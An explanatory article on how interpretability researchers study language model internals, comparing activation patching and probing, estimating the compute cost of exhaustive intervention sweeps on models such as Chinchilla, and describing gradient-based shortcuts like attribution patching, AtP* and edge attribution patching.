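# Causal interventions and correlational analysis in very large language models: what each costs and what each can show

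## Two ways to study a model's internal activity

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its developers specify how it learns but not what it learns, so reading its code doesn't reveal how it arrives at a given answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out from the network's internal calculations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with behavioural testing, which compares only the model's inputs and outputs.

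Researchers can study a model's internal activity in two ways. They can intervene, which means changing an internal value during a run and measuring what happens to the output. Or they can record internal values over many inputs, without changing them, and look for patterns. Interventions give evidence about causes, but each one requires a new run of the model. Recordings give correlations and take much less compute, a difference that grows with the size of the model.

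### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Before the model runs, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token has a position in the sequence. The model turns each token into a vector called its embedding. That vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and there is one at every position. Llama2-7B, an open model from 2023, has 32 layers, and its residual stream at each position is a list of 4,096 numbers.

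A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for that position and each earlier one. It compares the query with the keys, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to mix the values into an update for the current position. Later positions have no influence on earlier ones, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out. The MLP works on one position at a time. It computes a large set of numbers, its neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to the neuron's value. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the whole layer comes to

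residual stream after the layer = residual stream before it + attention output + MLP output.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Any number or vector the model computes along the way is an activation. One run from input to output is a forward pass. A component is any part of the model whose activation a researcher can replace separately, and it can be as large as a layer or as small as a neuron.

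### One activation patch

The standard intervention is activation patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a Google DeepMind paper on making the technique cheaper, used a pair of prompts that shows how it works. The clean prompt gives "City: Barcelona" and then, on a new line, "Country:". The correct next token is "Spain". The other prompt has "Beijing" in place of "Barcelona", and its correct next token is "China". Each place name takes up a single token, so the two prompts line up position by position and differ at only one. A patch then goes like this:

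1. Run the model on the Beijing prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the Barcelona prompt and note the probability of "Spain".
3. Pick one component, for instance a single MLP neuron at the position of the city name. Run the Barcelona prompt again, but overwrite that neuron's value with the stored value from Beijing. Let the rest of the calculation continue from there.
4. Note the probability of "Spain" again.

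For a component n, the effect of the patch is

I(n) = L(model with n replaced) − L(model unchanged),

where L is the negative log probability of "Spain". A high L means that the model gives "Spain" little probability, so a positive I(n) means that the patch hurt. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "Spain" has a probability of 0.8 in the unchanged run and 0.2 in the patched one. L rises from 0.22 to 1.61, and I(n) is 1.39. A negative I(n) would mean that the Beijing value made "Spain" more likely. Kramár and colleagues average I(n) over prompt pairs where they have several, and take the absolute value as the component's contribution.

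Some results follow from the architecture alone. For any component at the position of the word "City", I(n) is exactly zero. The prompts are identical up to that point and later tokens cannot affect earlier positions, so the stored value equals the value it replaces. At the other extreme, replacing the entire residual stream at the last position after the final layer would produce the logits of the Beijing prompt, whatever the earlier layers had done. The informative patches lie between these cases and tend to cover a small part of the model. Kramár and colleagues, for example, treat each MLP neuron at each token position as a separate component.

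A patch only tests for what differs between the prompts. Barcelona and Beijing are both cities, and both prompts are in English and ask for a country. A component that makes the model produce the name of a country will therefore have much the same activation in both runs, and swapping it will do little. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, regard this as the advantage of patching over the older practice of setting activations to zero, which disturbs everything a component carries. Patching lets the experimenter choose what to vary and hold the rest fixed, but for the same reason it supports no claim about prompts unlike the ones in the experiment.

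Researchers also choose how to measure the output. Many use the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, here "Spain" minus "China", instead of the log probability of one answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend this difference, partly because plain probability can miss components that push against the right answer. Kramár and colleagues caution that the difference depends on which wrong answer the experimenter picks, and that some prompts have several plausible completions.

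### Breaking an answer and restoring it

In the patch above, researchers insert a value from the Beijing prompt into the clean Barcelona run and check whether the model still answers "Spain". This is called noising, although it need not involve random noise. In denoising, they run the Beijing prompt, insert one stored activation from the Barcelona run, and check whether the model now answers "Spain". Noising tests whether an activation is necessary for the answer, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer.

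Noising and denoising can give different results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy circuit in which component C depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, noising finds both, because breaking either one breaks the answer. Denoising finds neither, because restoring one leaves the other corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, denoising finds both, because restoring either is enough, and noising finds neither, because breaking one leaves the other intact.

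Real models contain arrangements of the second kind. Some attention heads do little until another head fails, and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so a noising experiment would detect only about 30% of the original head's contribution. A small I(n) is therefore weaker evidence than a large one. Denoising can also mislead, because an activation late in the model already contains the results of earlier computation. Restoring it may bring back the answer without showing where the model computed it.

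Causal tracing is a form of denoising that needs no second prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to investigate where a model stores facts. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they ran the model once normally and stored its activations. They then ran it with Gaussian noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings, which was usually enough to stop the model from predicting "Seattle". In further runs they kept the noise but restored a single activation to its clean value, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

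Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15 and the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points. When they restored only MLP outputs at that token, the recovery peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for attention outputs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes its last token.

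The sharpness of that result depends on how the experimenter damages the prompt. Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of facts, comparing noise with swapping in a similar subject, as when "Beijing" replaces "Barcelona". The peak in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise, and hardly stood out with the swap. They suspect that noise gives the layers inputs unlike those they receive in normal use. In a separate task on GPT-2 small, noise made one attention head look harmful, though earlier work had found it helpful, and the head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared. They call this evidence tentative and do not claim that the original result was an illusion; in some arithmetic tasks, the swap gave the sharper peak. Still, they recommend the swap, and Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that noise had largely gone out of use. *Expert-Aware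 Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) still uses noise, at the same three standard deviations, on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many MLPs.

### A probe on the same activations

A correlational study can use the same forward passes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes training the probe and the original model in separate steps. The original model is already trained and stays frozen. The researcher runs it on labelled examples, records the activations at some layer, and trains the probe to predict the labels from them.

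To build a country probe, a researcher needs far more than two cities. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides 3,552, with the country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude of each. The researcher runs the model on a prompt about each city and stores the residual stream at the last token of the city's name in, say, layer 15. The researcher then fits the probe, a linear classifier that gives each country a score and predicts the one with the highest. If the probe predicts Spain for Barcelona and is also right about most other cities, the country is decodable at that layer.

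Even this modest conclusion may not hold, because a probe could memorise that the vector for Barcelona goes with Spain. It would then have learned the list of cities and revealed nothing about the model. Testing the probe on cities left out of its training guards against this, and Huang and colleagues hold back half of theirs for development and testing. A baseline also helps, since Belinkov reports that probes can extract a good deal even from a network with random weights. The probe may also be detecting something other than country. Cities in one country mostly share a language and a time zone, so a classifier that relies on either will look like a country probe. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form that a linear classifier cannot extract.

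Even if the probe passes all these tests, its accuracy does not show that the model uses the information when it answers "Spain". The probe learns only from the activations at layer 15 and the labels, not from the model's output. Deleting every layer after the fifteenth would stop the model from answering properly but leave the probe's accuracy unchanged. The accuracy therefore cannot show whether the later layers use the information or whether it is an unused leftover from earlier processing.

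Probes have an advantage over plain patches because each probe is built to detect specific information. Replacing the whole residual stream at "Barcelona" with the one from "Beijing" changes the country, the language, the continent and everything else that differs between the two cities. A large I(n) therefore shows that something in the activation matters, but not what. Huang and colleagues combine the approaches by swapping only part of an activation, such as the directions a probe uses. In their example, the model completes "Paris is in the continent of" with that part replaced by its value from a sentence about Tokyo. If the model answers "Asia", that part carries the continent. They then make the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should remain "French". Directions from a probe do not always pass such tests.

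### Association and intervention

The distinction between correlational and causal questions is older than language models. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged questions about cause and effect on a ladder. The lowest rung is association, which concerns how seeing x should change one's belief about y. A doctor reasons this way when a symptom suggests a disease. The next rung is intervention, which concerns what happens to y if someone sets x, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. Pearl writes the first as p(y | x) and the second as p(y | do(x)), where *do(x)* stands for an ideal intervention. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) compares this ideal intervention to a randomised experiment.

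Correlation and causal effect can differ when the activation x and the output y have a common cause. In a transformer, that cause is the prompt. The word "Barcelona" determines the activation at the city's position and also raises the probability of "Spain" at the output. Over thousands of prompts, the activation and the answer will therefore vary together, even if the route to the answer bypasses that activation. A patch removes this ambiguity by replacing the activation with its value from a Beijing prompt while the prompt still contains "Barcelona", so any change in the output must come from the activation. Kramár and colleagues use Pearl's *do* in their definition of I(n) for this reason.

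Language models are unusually good subjects for such experiments. A medical trial needs many patients because nobody can both give a person the drug and withhold it at the same time. A network's calculation is fully known and repeatable under fixed conditions, so a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change a single number the second time. The researcher can then answer even counterfactual questions, the third and highest rung of Pearl's ladder, which ask what would have happened in this particular case if x had been different.

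Recording more activations makes a probe more accurate, but its result is still correlational because, as *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains, data from one rung of the causal ladder generally leave the answers on higher rungs undetermined. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises researchers to use probes only to generate hypotheses, and to confirm those hypotheses with interventions or other methods.

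The advice is sound, but following it everywhere takes a lot of compute. A sweep patches every component one at a time, with a forward pass for each, and a large model can have billions of components. Recording activity from every layer takes only one forward pass per prompt. Some methods also estimate the results of patches without running them all.

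## What it costs to test every component

The compute bill for a sweep is the product of three numbers:

cost of a sweep = prompt pairs × components × cost of one forward pass.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) also puts the count at O(nk) forward passes for n data points and k components. Each prompt pair needs two unpatched runs as well, but these add little to the total in a large sweep.

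A model with N parameters needs about 2NT operations to process a prompt of T tokens in a forward pass, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. A backward pass takes about twice as many operations, so training on D tokens, which requires both passes, takes about 6ND. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model, uses this approximation. The approximation leaves out the work of comparing queries with keys, which adds only 1 or 2% in the example below but matters for very long prompts.

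### The bill for Chinchilla

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters in 80 layers. Its residual stream is 8,192 numbers wide, and each MLP has four times as many neurons, 32,768, which makes 2.6 million neurons in all. As before, each neuron at each token position counts as a separate component. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens that gives 2.7 billion components, the figure Kramár and colleagues use to show why sweeps become expensive. The bill for one pair of prompts is then:

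- one pass: 2 × 70 billion × 1,024 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations
- one sweep: 2.7 billion × 1.4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.8 × 10²³ operations
- training the model on 1.4 trillion tokens: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

Testing every neuron for its effect on a single prediction would take about two thirds as much computation as training the model. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on this kind of work, so it would need about 30 years to run all the tests.

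An efficient program would store and reuse the results that a patch leaves unchanged. A patch at layer 40 doesn't affect the first 39 layers, and a patch at token 500 doesn't affect the first 499 positions. Averaged over all patches, half the layers and half the positions still need recomputing, so the total computation falls to about a quarter, or 10²³ operations, which is still a sixth of the training compute. If the two prompts begin identically, the experimenter can also skip every position before the first difference. When they first differ halfway through, this reduces the computation by another factor of four.

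Testing larger components saves far more compute. The table shows the compute needed for one pair of 1,024-token prompts without any reuse, and the time it would take on a single H100 at the rate above.

| What each patch replaces | Forward passes | Operations | Relative to training | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after one layer, at one position | 82,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.002% | 8 hours |
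| One attention head, at one position | 5.2 million | 7.5 × 10²⁰ | 0.13% | 22 days |
| One neuron, at one position | 2.7 billion | 3.8 × 10²³ | 65% | 30 years |
| Connection between two heads, all positions together | 13 million | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 0.3% | 54 days |
| Connection between two neurons, all positions together | 3.4 trillion | 4.9 × 10²⁶ | 830 times | 39,000 years |

The last two rows count connections between components, which researchers test when they want to know how information travels and not only which components matter. Because all components share the residual stream, each one connects directly to every component in a later layer, so n components have roughly n²/2 connections. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes how to patch a single connection from A to B. B's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so the experimenter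 subtracts A's original output from that sum and adds A's output from the other prompt. Everything else in the model still receives A's original output. Patching one connection is no harder than an ordinary patch, but there are far too many pairs of neurons to test them all. The table's figures treat all token positions together, and testing each position separately would require even more patches.

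All these figures are for one pair of prompts, and a result from one pair may depend on its names or wording. Kramár and colleagues averaged over 120 pairs in one experiment, using much shorter prompts and a smaller model. Testing every neuron in Chinchilla on 120 pairs of 1,024-token prompts would take 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations, almost 80 times the compute used to train the model.

Testing every component of even a small network can take a lot of compute when the results are averaged over many inputs. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied models that control robots, including GR00T N1.7, whose action module has 32 layers. They sampled 10,000 steps from recorded robot demonstrations and altered the instructions in five ways, so patching each layer once in every case could take up to 1.6 million passes. They first estimated the effects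 with gradients, then patched only the layers that stood out.

### How the bill grows

A larger model has more components, and each pass through it costs more. Suppose that developers enlarge a model without changing its shape, so that the number of layers grows in proportion to the width d. Then:

- parameters grow as layers × d², which is d³, so d grows as N^(1/3)
- neurons grow as layers × d, which is d², or N^(2/3)
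- one pass grows as N

With the prompt length fixed, the compute needed for a sweep over neurons therefore grows as N^(2/3) × N = N^(5/3), so a model with ten times the parameters needs about 46 times the compute. Compute for a sweep over attention heads grows at the same rate if head size stays constant. The number of layers grows only as N^(1/3), so compute for a sweep over layers grows as N^(4/3).

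Real models do not keep a fixed shape as they grow, so the exponent of 5/3 is only a guide to the trend. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, has the same 80 layers as Chinchilla but is twice as wide. It has four times the parameters but only twice the neurons, so the sweep takes eight times as much compute, while the formula predicts about ten times as much.

Training compute grows faster than the compute for a neuron sweep. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* recommends increasing parameters (N) and training tokens in roughly equal proportion, which makes training compute grow as N². The compute for a neuron sweep therefore rises in absolute terms but falls relative to training, as N^(−1/3). For a trillion-parameter model, the paper projects 1.27 × 10²⁶ training operations, 216 times Chinchilla's. If that model kept Chinchilla's proportions, a neuron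 sweep would take about 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 84 times as many as for Chinchilla but only a quarter of the larger model's training compute. The compute for sweeps over connections between neurons grows as N^(7/3), so it rises even relative to training.

Developers now also train on far more data than that recipe suggests. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times what the Chinchilla ratio calls for. A sweep of a Chinchilla-shaped model with that much training would take about 6% of its training compute. But most researchers, such as a university group studying an open model, have no budget on the scale of the developer's training run, so the absolute cost of a sweep matters more to them than its falling share of training compute.

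Prompt length can matter more than model size. Doubling the prompt doubles both the number of components and the computation in each pass, so the sweep takes four times as much computation. For the Barcelona prompt from the previous section, which has about seven tokens, patching every neuron at every position in Chinchilla takes around 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or half a day on one H100 if the software keeps the chip busy. The same sweep at 1,024 tokens takes 30 years. Computation grows even faster for very long prompts, because comparing queries with keys takes time proportional to the square of the length. In a model of Chinchilla's shape, these comparisons take more computation than the rest of the pass beyond around 100,000 tokens, and the growth in the sweep's total computation then approaches the cube of the prompt length.

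In many recent models, the compute needed for a pass is no longer tied to total size. Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* page lists 61 layers and 384 experts, of which the model selects eight for each token, so only 32 billion parameters are active at a time. A pass over 1,024 tokens takes about 6.6 × 10¹³ operations, less than half what Chinchilla needs. Most neurons are also inactive on a given token, which shortens the list of components to test. But the two prompts in a pair may send the same position to different experts, and then a neuron that is active in one run has no counterpart in the other.

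### Memory, access and long transcripts

A mixture-of-experts model reduces computation but not memory use, because any expert may be needed for the next token. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, put the model size limit for a well-equipped laboratory at about 70 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of chip memory, so just loading it takes more than a dozen H100s, before any patching.

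Splitting a model over many chips also complicates the experiment. Each chip may hold only part of an activation, so the code has to track where it is and when it is complete. The interpretability company Goodfire faced this problem when it ran Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier trillion-parameter model in the same family, on eight chips. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains that the company's engineers recorded the residual stream only at the point in each layer where the chips had already combined their results, so they didn't have to assemble partial values. Changing an activation takes more care than reading one, because every chip that uses the value must receive the same change.

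Fast serving software merges tokens from unrelated requests into one batch and splits long prompts into pieces, so an experimenter must track which activations belong to which prompt. Goodfire's system, which does this tracking, processed 14,000 tokens per second on one machine with eight chips while recording activations. The company estimates that a simpler approach would have taken many times longer.

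Stored activations also take up space. A patching experiment needs the values from the second prompt. Saving them for all the neurons in Chinchilla over 1,024 tokens takes about 5 gigabytes, which is easy to manage. Correlational work often needs far more storage because it looks for patterns across many texts. Goodfire recorded one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking over 3 billion tokens, which took about 33 terabytes after compression. Saving all 61 layers at that rate would take about 2,000 terabytes. Processing the same number of tokens would be enough for 2.9 million patches on 1,024-token prompts, so a large recording project can use as much compute as a substantial set of interventions.

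Reasoning models and agents take more compute to test because they may write thousands of tokens before they reach an answer or take an action. Kimi-K2.6 accepts up to 256,000 tokens at once, 250 times the length in the Chinchilla example. A neuron sweep of Chinchilla at that length would take at least 62,500 times as much compute as in that example, or about 40,000 times the compute used to train the model.

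The outcome a researcher wants to measure may also appear much later in the text than the patch. Suppose a researcher changes an activation early in a chain of reasoning to see whether the model still reaches the same conclusion. The patch may change all the text that follows, so the model has to write the rest again. A model can process a finished text in parallel but must generate new text one token at a time, which is much slower on the same chips. Most systems also choose tokens partly at random, so the researcher needs many continuations both with and without the patch to tell a real effect from chance. With 20 continuations per patch, testing each component takes 20 long generations instead of one pass.

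The researcher can run a version of the experiment that takes less compute by keeping the recorded text fixed, applying the patch, and measuring how the probability of a later word changes. This again takes one pass. It shows how the patch affects that word given the original reasoning, but not whether the model would have reasoned its way to a different answer.

### One intervention is affordable

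*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues first released in January 2026, makes a more careful version of the common claim that causal methods do not scale. It states that beyond 100 billion parameters the cost of "fine-grained causal localization grows prohibitively", which forces researchers to choose between detail and feasibility. It also describes exhaustive interventions on modern models as computationally infeasible.

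Whether a sweep is feasible depends on how fine-grained it is as well as on the model's size, and there is no sharp change at 100 billion parameters. Chinchilla is smaller than that, and a neuron sweep of it on a long prompt is already out of reach for nearly everyone. A coarser sweep is feasible even on much larger models. At Goodfire's 14,000 tokens per second, patching a trillion-parameter model's residual stream after each of 61 layers at each of 1,024 positions would take about an hour and a quarter on one machine. This assumes that patching runs as fast as recording, and it covers only one pair of prompts. Testing 100 pairs would take about five days, which is within the means of a modest research project.

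A single intervention takes even less computation because it needs only one pass, which takes less than a tenth of a second for a 1,024-token prompt on the same machine. If a researcher already suspects a particular component, the size of the model hardly affects whether a causal test is possible. The computation grows when the researcher doesn't know where to look and has to test many components. Nanda similarly writes in *Attribution Patching* that patching is "pretty OK" for small models or coarse components but soon becomes impractical for specific neurons or pairs of heads. He also concedes that comparisons with a brute-force sweep are somewhat unfair, since a researcher can patch a head at all positions together and split up only the heads that matter.

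In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues used a few interventions to study how Chinchilla turns knowledge of the right answer to a multiple-choice question into the right letter. A smaller model would not have worked, because the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, while the full model scored 68%. At the final token, Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs that could contribute to the choice. Patching each one separately would have taken 5,200 forward passes per prompt pair.

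Lieberum and colleagues first calculated how much each component adds directly to the score for the right letter, which requires no patching. Apart from a rescaling step, the logits are the sum of contributions from all the components, so a single run is enough to measure every direct contribution. Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 components supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. They then patched those 45 one by one and all together. The joint patch carried over almost all of the model's ability to choose the right letter.

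The individual patches were still necessary because their results often differed from the first calculation. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation. A head in layer 24 had a far larger effect than its direct contribution suggested, because it passes information to later heads that select the letter. That head made the list only because it also contributed directly. A component that works entirely through others would not have appeared, and as Kramár and colleagues point out, this includes everything at earlier token positions. The study therefore found the last steps of the computation in a 70-billion-parameter model with little compute, but it did not search the whole model.

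### What current tools allow

For some years, few researchers experimented on large models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and compared the models in those papers by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, although much stronger open models were available. The survey cannot show how much of this was due to the cost of compute and how much to the difficulty of the engineering, and some researchers may have preferred small models because they are easier to understand.

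One way to reduce the expense is to share hardware. With the NNsight software library, a researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer. The library converts it into a description of which activations to read or replace, then sends that to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded and runs experiments on them for many users. The system can run interventions on Llama 3.1 405B, and NDIF now also offers DeepSeek-R1 models free of charge, according to its *NNsight* page. Sharing spares each group the expense of keeping a model in memory between experiments, but it does not reduce the number of interventions in a sweep.

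Other tools provide access to activations within the software that companies use to serve models. *vLLM-Lens*, which the UK's AI Security Institute released in April 2026, can read the residual stream and add chosen vectors to it, an intervention called steering. Its developers tested it by running three lie-detection probes on 371 samples. The test took about two minutes on two chips for Gemma 3 27B and under four and a half minutes on sixteen chips for the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5, or about 18 times as much chip time.

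On a 30-billion-parameter model, the tool ran 8 to 45 times faster than the alternatives its developers tried. They ran the comparison on the cluster they had tuned the tool for, and they expect a new version of NNsight to catch up. Even so, the choice of software can evidently change the computing time of an experiment by more than the factor of four saved by reusing unchanged layers and positions. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) describes another tool of this type, which records and alters internal states and slows text generation only slightly.

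Some interventions on the largest open-weight models are therefore already routine. Goodfire has steered Kimi K2 Thinking during its reasoning, turning individual concepts up or down as the model generated text. But *vLLM-Lens* works only on the residual stream, so a researcher who wants to patch single heads or neurons in a model of that size must extend it or use a slower, more flexible tool. Outside researchers cannot patch the leading commercial models at all, because the developers keep the parameters secret.

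## Estimating every intervention from gradients

A researcher who has a model's parameters can avoid most of the computation in a sweep by using attribution patching, which estimates the results of the patches from gradients instead of running each patch. Nanda, who worked on the technique at Anthropic, presents it as a fast way to find components worth testing, not as a replacement for the tests.

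### From patches to slopes

Take one MLP neuron at the position of "Barcelona". A patch moves it from its clean value to its value on the Beijing prompt, and L changes in response. If a graph of L against the neuron's value were a straight line, the researcher could work out the change by multiplying the distance moved by the slope. The graph is really a curve, but a first-order Taylor expansion replaces it with its tangent at the clean value:

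L(other value) ≈ L(clean value) + (other value − clean value) · ∂L/∂n

Here ∂L/∂n is the gradient of L at the clean value. Subtracting L(clean value) from both sides gives the estimated effect of the patch:

estimated I(n) = (other value − clean value) · ∂L/∂n

If the neuron's value is 0.5 on the Barcelona prompt and 2.0 on the Beijing prompt, and L rises by 0.4 per unit increase in that value, the estimate is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. When the component is a vector, such as the output of an attention head, the gradient has one slope for each entry, and the dot product of the gradient and the change in the vector adds up the contributions of all the entries.

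A backward pass starts from L and applies the chain rule layer by layer towards the input, so a single pass yields the gradient for every activation in the model. The method needs one forward pass on each of the two prompts, to store their activations, and one backward pass on the clean prompt. Each estimate then takes only a subtraction and a multiplication. Since a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, however many components there are. For every neuron in Chinchilla at every position of a 1,024-token prompt, the computing time on one H100 falls from 30 years to about a second and a half. The backward pass needs extra memory because it reuses stored results from the forward pass.

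Nanda calculated the reduction in compute for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 25 attention heads each. On a 100-token prompt, patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes. The gradient method takes the equivalent of four, a 30,000-fold reduction. Nanda calls this comparison "somewhat unfair", because a researcher could first patch each of the 1,200 heads at all positions together, then patch only the top 20 at each position separately. That search takes 3,200 passes, 800 times as many as the gradient method. For single neurons, patching each one at every position takes 31 million passes, nearly eight million times as many as the gradient method.

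The estimate for a layer's attention output is exactly the sum of the estimates for its heads, which makes the method easy to program. Real effects don't always add up this way, because a later component may respond only when two earlier ones change together.

### Saturation and cancellation

Overestimating a component's effect does little harm, because the researcher will find the error when they run a real patch, but they may never test a component whose effect is greatly underestimated. Kramár and colleagues traced many of these false negatives to saturation and cancellation.

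Saturation occurs where the curve is nearly flat at the clean value but steep further along. Attention weights are a common example. When one key changes and everything else stays fixed, the weight on that token follows a sigmoid curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x depends on how well the key matches the query. Suppose a head attends almost entirely to one token, with x = 8, and the patch lowers x to −2:

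- true change: σ(−2) − σ(8) = 0.119 − 0.9997 ≈ −0.88
- slope at x = 8: about 0.000335
- estimated change: −10 × 0.000335 ≈ −0.003

The patch removes most of the head's attention to that token, but the estimate is about 260 times too small. The opposite patch, from −2 to 8, starts where the slope is 0.105, so its estimate is 1.05, not far from the true change of 0.88. The size of the error can therefore depend on which of the two prompts supplies the gradient.

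Cancellation can occur when a component affects the output by more than one route. A neuron's output contributes directly to the logits, but it also feeds into later layers, which may change the logits in the opposite direction. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the total is 0.1. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

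Kramár and colleagues looked for this pattern in three neurons whose effects plain attribution patching had badly underestimated. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that have a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

The approximation's error is occasionally useful. When backup heads compensate for a patched head, the real patch may show almost no effect. Nanda points out that a linear estimate can miss this compensation and still identify the original head as important.

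### The repairs in AtP*

AtP*, the improved method from Kramár and colleagues, fixes each problem separately. For saturation, it calculates the attention softmax exactly. It inserts the other prompt's key or query, computes the new attention weights, and multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient of L with respect to them. The linear approximation then covers only the steps after the softmax. In the sigmoid example, the exact value of −0.88 replaces the estimate of −0.003.

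Changing one key scales the attention weights on all the other tokens by the same factor. Kramár and colleagues use this fact to avoid recalculating the weights separately for every key, so the work grows with the square of the prompt length instead of the cube. For all keys and queries together, the repair takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

GradDrop corrects for cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer. Each pass sets the gradient through a different layer's output to zero, which removes every route through that layer. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, with a small adjustment for the component's own layer.

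In the example above, suppose the model has 40 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1.0, dropping the neuron's own layer gives zero, and dropping any of the other 38 gives 0.01. The adjusted average is (1.0 + 38 × 0.01)/39, or about 0.035. This is only a third of the true effect but three and a half times the plain estimate, so the neuron moves up the list of components to test.

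GradDrop takes one extra backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results. For Chinchilla's 80 layers, that is equivalent to 160 forward passes, or 81 with reuse. This is many more than the four passes of plain attribution patching, but far fewer than the billions in a full sweep. GradDrop helps less when the researcher averages over many prompt pairs, because component effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another.

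### Tests on Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on four models from the open Pythia family, with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. They measured the components' true effects with real patches, then counted how many forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest effects. The count included the real patches used to check each method's candidates.

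The prompts included the Barcelona pair and an indirect object identification (IOI) test. In IOI, a sentence introduces two people, such as Michael and Jessica, and stops just before naming the person Michael gave a drink to. The model should continue with "Jessica". The tests also covered 120 IOI pairs, 100 pairs that call for "a" or "an", and two unrelated pieces of text.

Attribution patching found the important components with less computation than the alternatives, including patching random groups of components together. On single prompt pairs, AtP* missed fewer important components than plain attribution patching. In the 12-billion-parameter model, many of the plain method's worst misses were keys and queries, and computing the softmax exactly corrected most of them. Performance dropped only slightly on the unrelated texts, so the method does not seem to depend on carefully matched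 prompts.

On the IOI pairs, AtP* ranked components noticeably worse for denoising than for noising, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation. Causal tracing is a denoising experiment, so the Pythia results are weaker evidence that AtP* works for it than for noising.

The tests also measured whether the methods ranked components roughly correctly, not whether the estimated effects were the right size. A rough ranking is enough for choosing what to test, but it does not justify reporting an estimate as the effect of a patch.

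### Estimating connections

Gradients save even more when researchers study connections, which far outnumber the components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of replacing what component A contributes to the input of component B:

(A's other output − A's clean output) · (gradient of L with respect to B's input)

The estimate for a pair of components A and B is the dot product of two factors, one depending only on A and the other only on B. The same three runs supply these factors for every component, so only the number of dot products grows with the number of pairs. In Chinchilla, computing the dot products for all 3.4 trillion connections between neurons would take about 40 hours on one H100 for a 1,024-token prompt, compared with 39,000 years for actually patching them.

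*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared EAP with ACDC, a program that uses real patches to remove unimportant connections one at a time. The comparison measured how closely each method's results matched circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand for three simple tasks. EAP came closest on two of the tasks, and a version of ACDC came closest on the third.

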